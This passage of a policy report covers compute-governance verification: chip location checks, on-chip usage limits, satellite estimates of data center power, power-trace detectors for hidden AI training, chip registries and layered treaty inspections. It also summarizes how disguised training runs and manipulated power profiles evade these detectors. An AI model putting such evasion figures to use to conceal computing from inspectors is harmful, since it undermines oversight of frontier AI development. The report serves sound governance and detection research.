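A determined owner with physical access might extract a chip's key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognizing each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead, a method that identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Neither keys nor fingerprinting has yet been used to track hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to hide them.

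A location check also works only on a chip that is installed, powered and connected. Avellar and Grunewald raise this problem for shipping and storage, but a power shortage would make it much worse, because chips might sit unplugged for months. Inspectors could still count those chips, and BIS could ask for some of them back.

### Chips that measure or limit their own use

An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, though, and an owner who controls the chip's software could interfere with them.

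Ansari describes two more secure designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and when it runs out, the block stops part of the chip until a regulator issues a new license. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The other design seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in or out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware of this kind to stop training runs that exceed an agreed size. Nobody had manufactured either design when Ansari wrote in April 2026.

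Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, then four more years before enough data centers have the new chips. A project that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks chipmaking could be spreading to more countries by then, perhaps as early as 2032, which would make it harder for a few governments to require the hardware. The hardware would also come too late for an American power shortage in 2027 or 2028.

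Developers may be able to work around the networking limits described earlier, since startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so the limits might still slow a leading developer.

### Estimating a site's size from outside

Utilities know how much electricity each customer uses, which is enough to identify a very large site, but small training runs don't stand out. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

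Where officials can't get utility records, they can use images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find data centers through news reports, permits and satellite pictures. They look for three things together: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Sometimes they also use thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is running. To estimate a site's size, they count the cooling units, as Cottier and Bye did at Horinger:

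IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity by comparing the unit's dimensions and fans with the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

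Most estimates are less exact. In theory, a cooling unit could have half or twice the estimated capacity, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI's results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites, but that range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers adjusted the model using some of the same data. A safer figure is their calculation that 80% of estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

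Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. Permits help in such cases. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts and settled on 147.

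By December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The researchers mostly studied sites whose owners had publicized them or sought permits. A government would have more trouble finding a secret data center, and even a good image doesn't identify the company renting the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images, which makes its work harder for others to repeat.

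### What a 100-megawatt site could hold

Epoch AI lists a planned Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia B200s that would need 262 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip with everything included. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 50,000 B200s. Suppose another site of the same size has chips that draw the same power but do a third of the work. The last column assumes that both sites run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

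| Chip | Number in 100 MW | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 50,000 | 114,000 | 26 days |
| A third as efficient | 50,000 | 38,000 | 77 days |

An outsider who knew only that each site drew 100 megawatts couldn't tell the sites apart. The gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger is almost as large. If the outsider had to estimate the power from images, which could be off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, the possible range would widen to 27,000–160,000 H100-equivalents.

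The number of chips that a given amount of power can run is also uncertain. By Epoch AI's general figures for overhead, 100 megawatts would run only 41,000 to 48,000 B200s, depending on the cooling. Servers may also draw less than their rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which an eight-H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18% below its rating, so an operator might be able to run about a fifth more chips on the same power.

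An inventory listing 50,000 B200s removes the threefold uncertainty and the doubt about the number of chips. It doesn't show whether anyone is using them, but a power meter can help. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a site with idle chips draws 20% to 25% of full power. If the B200 site stayed near 25 megawatts for a month, the owner would have done little computing there.

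### Telling training from other work

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with them. When chips answer users' requests, power use follows the time of day, and the rapid changes are less regular. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary electricity meters miss this difference because they record total use over much longer periods.

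*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports the best physical experiment, which used a single Nvidia H200. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and took 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings per second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. They trained a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that weren't in its training data.

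They then tried four ways of disguising training. A classifier built without examples of the disguise it was tested on detected at least 99% of the training in three cases. In the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule for that disguise. However, these results come from one chip, and inspectors would have to attach the probe inside the server.

Inspectors could look for hidden AI training by reading the sensors already in each GPU. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that uses nine built-in measurements taken once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method averaged 98.2% accuracy across 20 kinds of disguise but only 42.6% on the hardest. Its larger weakness is that the GPU's owner controls the software that supplies the readings.

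A meter on the whole building would be more practical than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that uses readings from such a meter and tested it on simulated data. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. This required at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

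A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three alarms a day at a site that was hiding nothing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a full day's readings into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Of the eight kinds of concealment they simulated, only one regularly evaded detection over five minutes, and the full-day test still caught at least 87% of those runs.

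Nobody has tested this at a real data center. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of requests overnight, may also look like training. An alarm would therefore be a good reason for an inspection but weak evidence for a penalty.

Someone willing to use enough extra time or computing can defeat every method in this section. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so the same work would take 1.4 to 3.2 times as long. In small training experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective concealment required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to get an equally good model. A company with spare chips and electricity might accept that, but one short of power would find it much harder to accept, so a power shortage should discourage this kind of cheating.

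### How much hidden work a meter can miss

A meter is worse at measuring the amount of computing than at recognizing its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power use as:

P = rF + P<sub>0</sub>

The equipment's total power draw is P = rF + P<sub>0</sub>, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P<sub>0</sub> is the power used for everything else. An inspector sees only P. The energy per operation varies widely with how the owner runs the chip, so the same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

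Researchers used measurements on Nvidia A100s to calculate how much undeclared work a normal-looking power record could conceal. In the worst case, where every uncertainty favors the cheater at once, it was 116% of the machine's capacity over that period. The figure can exceed 100% because they defined capacity by the type of arithmetic the owner declares, and chips do some other types faster. Even a schedule they designed to match an honest run's energy use hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity.

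The limit fell to 5.9% when the inspector had much more information and could rerun the declared work under the same conditions. A power meter can therefore provide a strong check when a company declares its work in detail, but only a weak one when it declares very little.

### Keeping a registry useful when chips are plentiful

Unlike export denial, a chip registry still works when chips are plentiful, but it becomes harder to run. It has to cover more chips and more owners, including buyers of used chips. It also has to keep tracking older chips after companies stop using them for frontier training, because better algorithms keep increasing what those chips can do.

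Small gaps in a chip registry also matter more as production grows. If a registry lost track of 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, the missing chips would have the computing power of 230,000 H100s, enough for two of the 100-megawatt B200 sites. Aarne and Petrie expect some unregistered chips to reach bad actors under any system, but think regulators could still oversee the most powerful models. That seems right for now, although people will be able to do more and more with a small unregistered cluster.

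The registry also depends on suppliers' cooperation. Washington can require Nvidia, but not Huawei, to record its customers. Huawei's output is small next to Nvidia's but enough to matter if it all went unrecorded. Power monitoring can partly fill this gap. Huawei's 2026 chips would need around three and a half times as much power as B200s doing the same work, so data centers using them would be easier to find. If Huawei's efficiency caught up and it won customers abroad, a Western registry would cover less of the market just as power monitoring became less effective.

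### Combined schemes for international agreements

Proposals for international agreements use several methods together because each misses different things. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into checking that declared work is what the owner says it is, and checking that no undeclared work is going on, either at known sites or in secret ones. They propose six layers of verification:

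- security features in the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power and other physical signs
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Besides using the sensors, inspectors would rerun part of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, and compare the total with the power used. This kind of extra information reduced the hidden share to 5.9% in the A100 study.

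Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If they were fully independent and a violation had an even chance of escaping each one, one in 64 violations would escape all six. More would probably escape in practice, because a government that can silence its engineers can probably also keep inspectors away from a building. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest, and they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

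*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further and would keep inspectors in declared data centers continuously, along with instruments for measuring power, heat and network traffic. It compares this to American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without a government inspector present. Companies would object to the loss of secrecy, but a state that agreed to limit AI training would need something close to this to trust that a rival was keeping to the same limits.

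Inspecting declared sites doesn't reveal secret ones. Avellar and Grunewald point out that early nuclear inspections relied heavily on visits to known facilities, which contributed to inspectors' failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. The International Atomic Energy Agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country. For AI, chip records could provide some of this information. If a country had imported 500,000 chips and inspectors could find only 400,000, they would know how much computing power was unaccounted for, even without knowing where it was.

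Belfield would combine an audited registry with location checks, and let suppliers switch off diverted chips by withholding a signal the chips need to run. Ansari doubts that many countries would accept chips that another government could turn off, and mentions a proposal to require a majority of participating governments to approve a shutdown. Tracking without a remote switch would be easier to agree on, but then someone would have to recover the missing chips or punish whoever took them.
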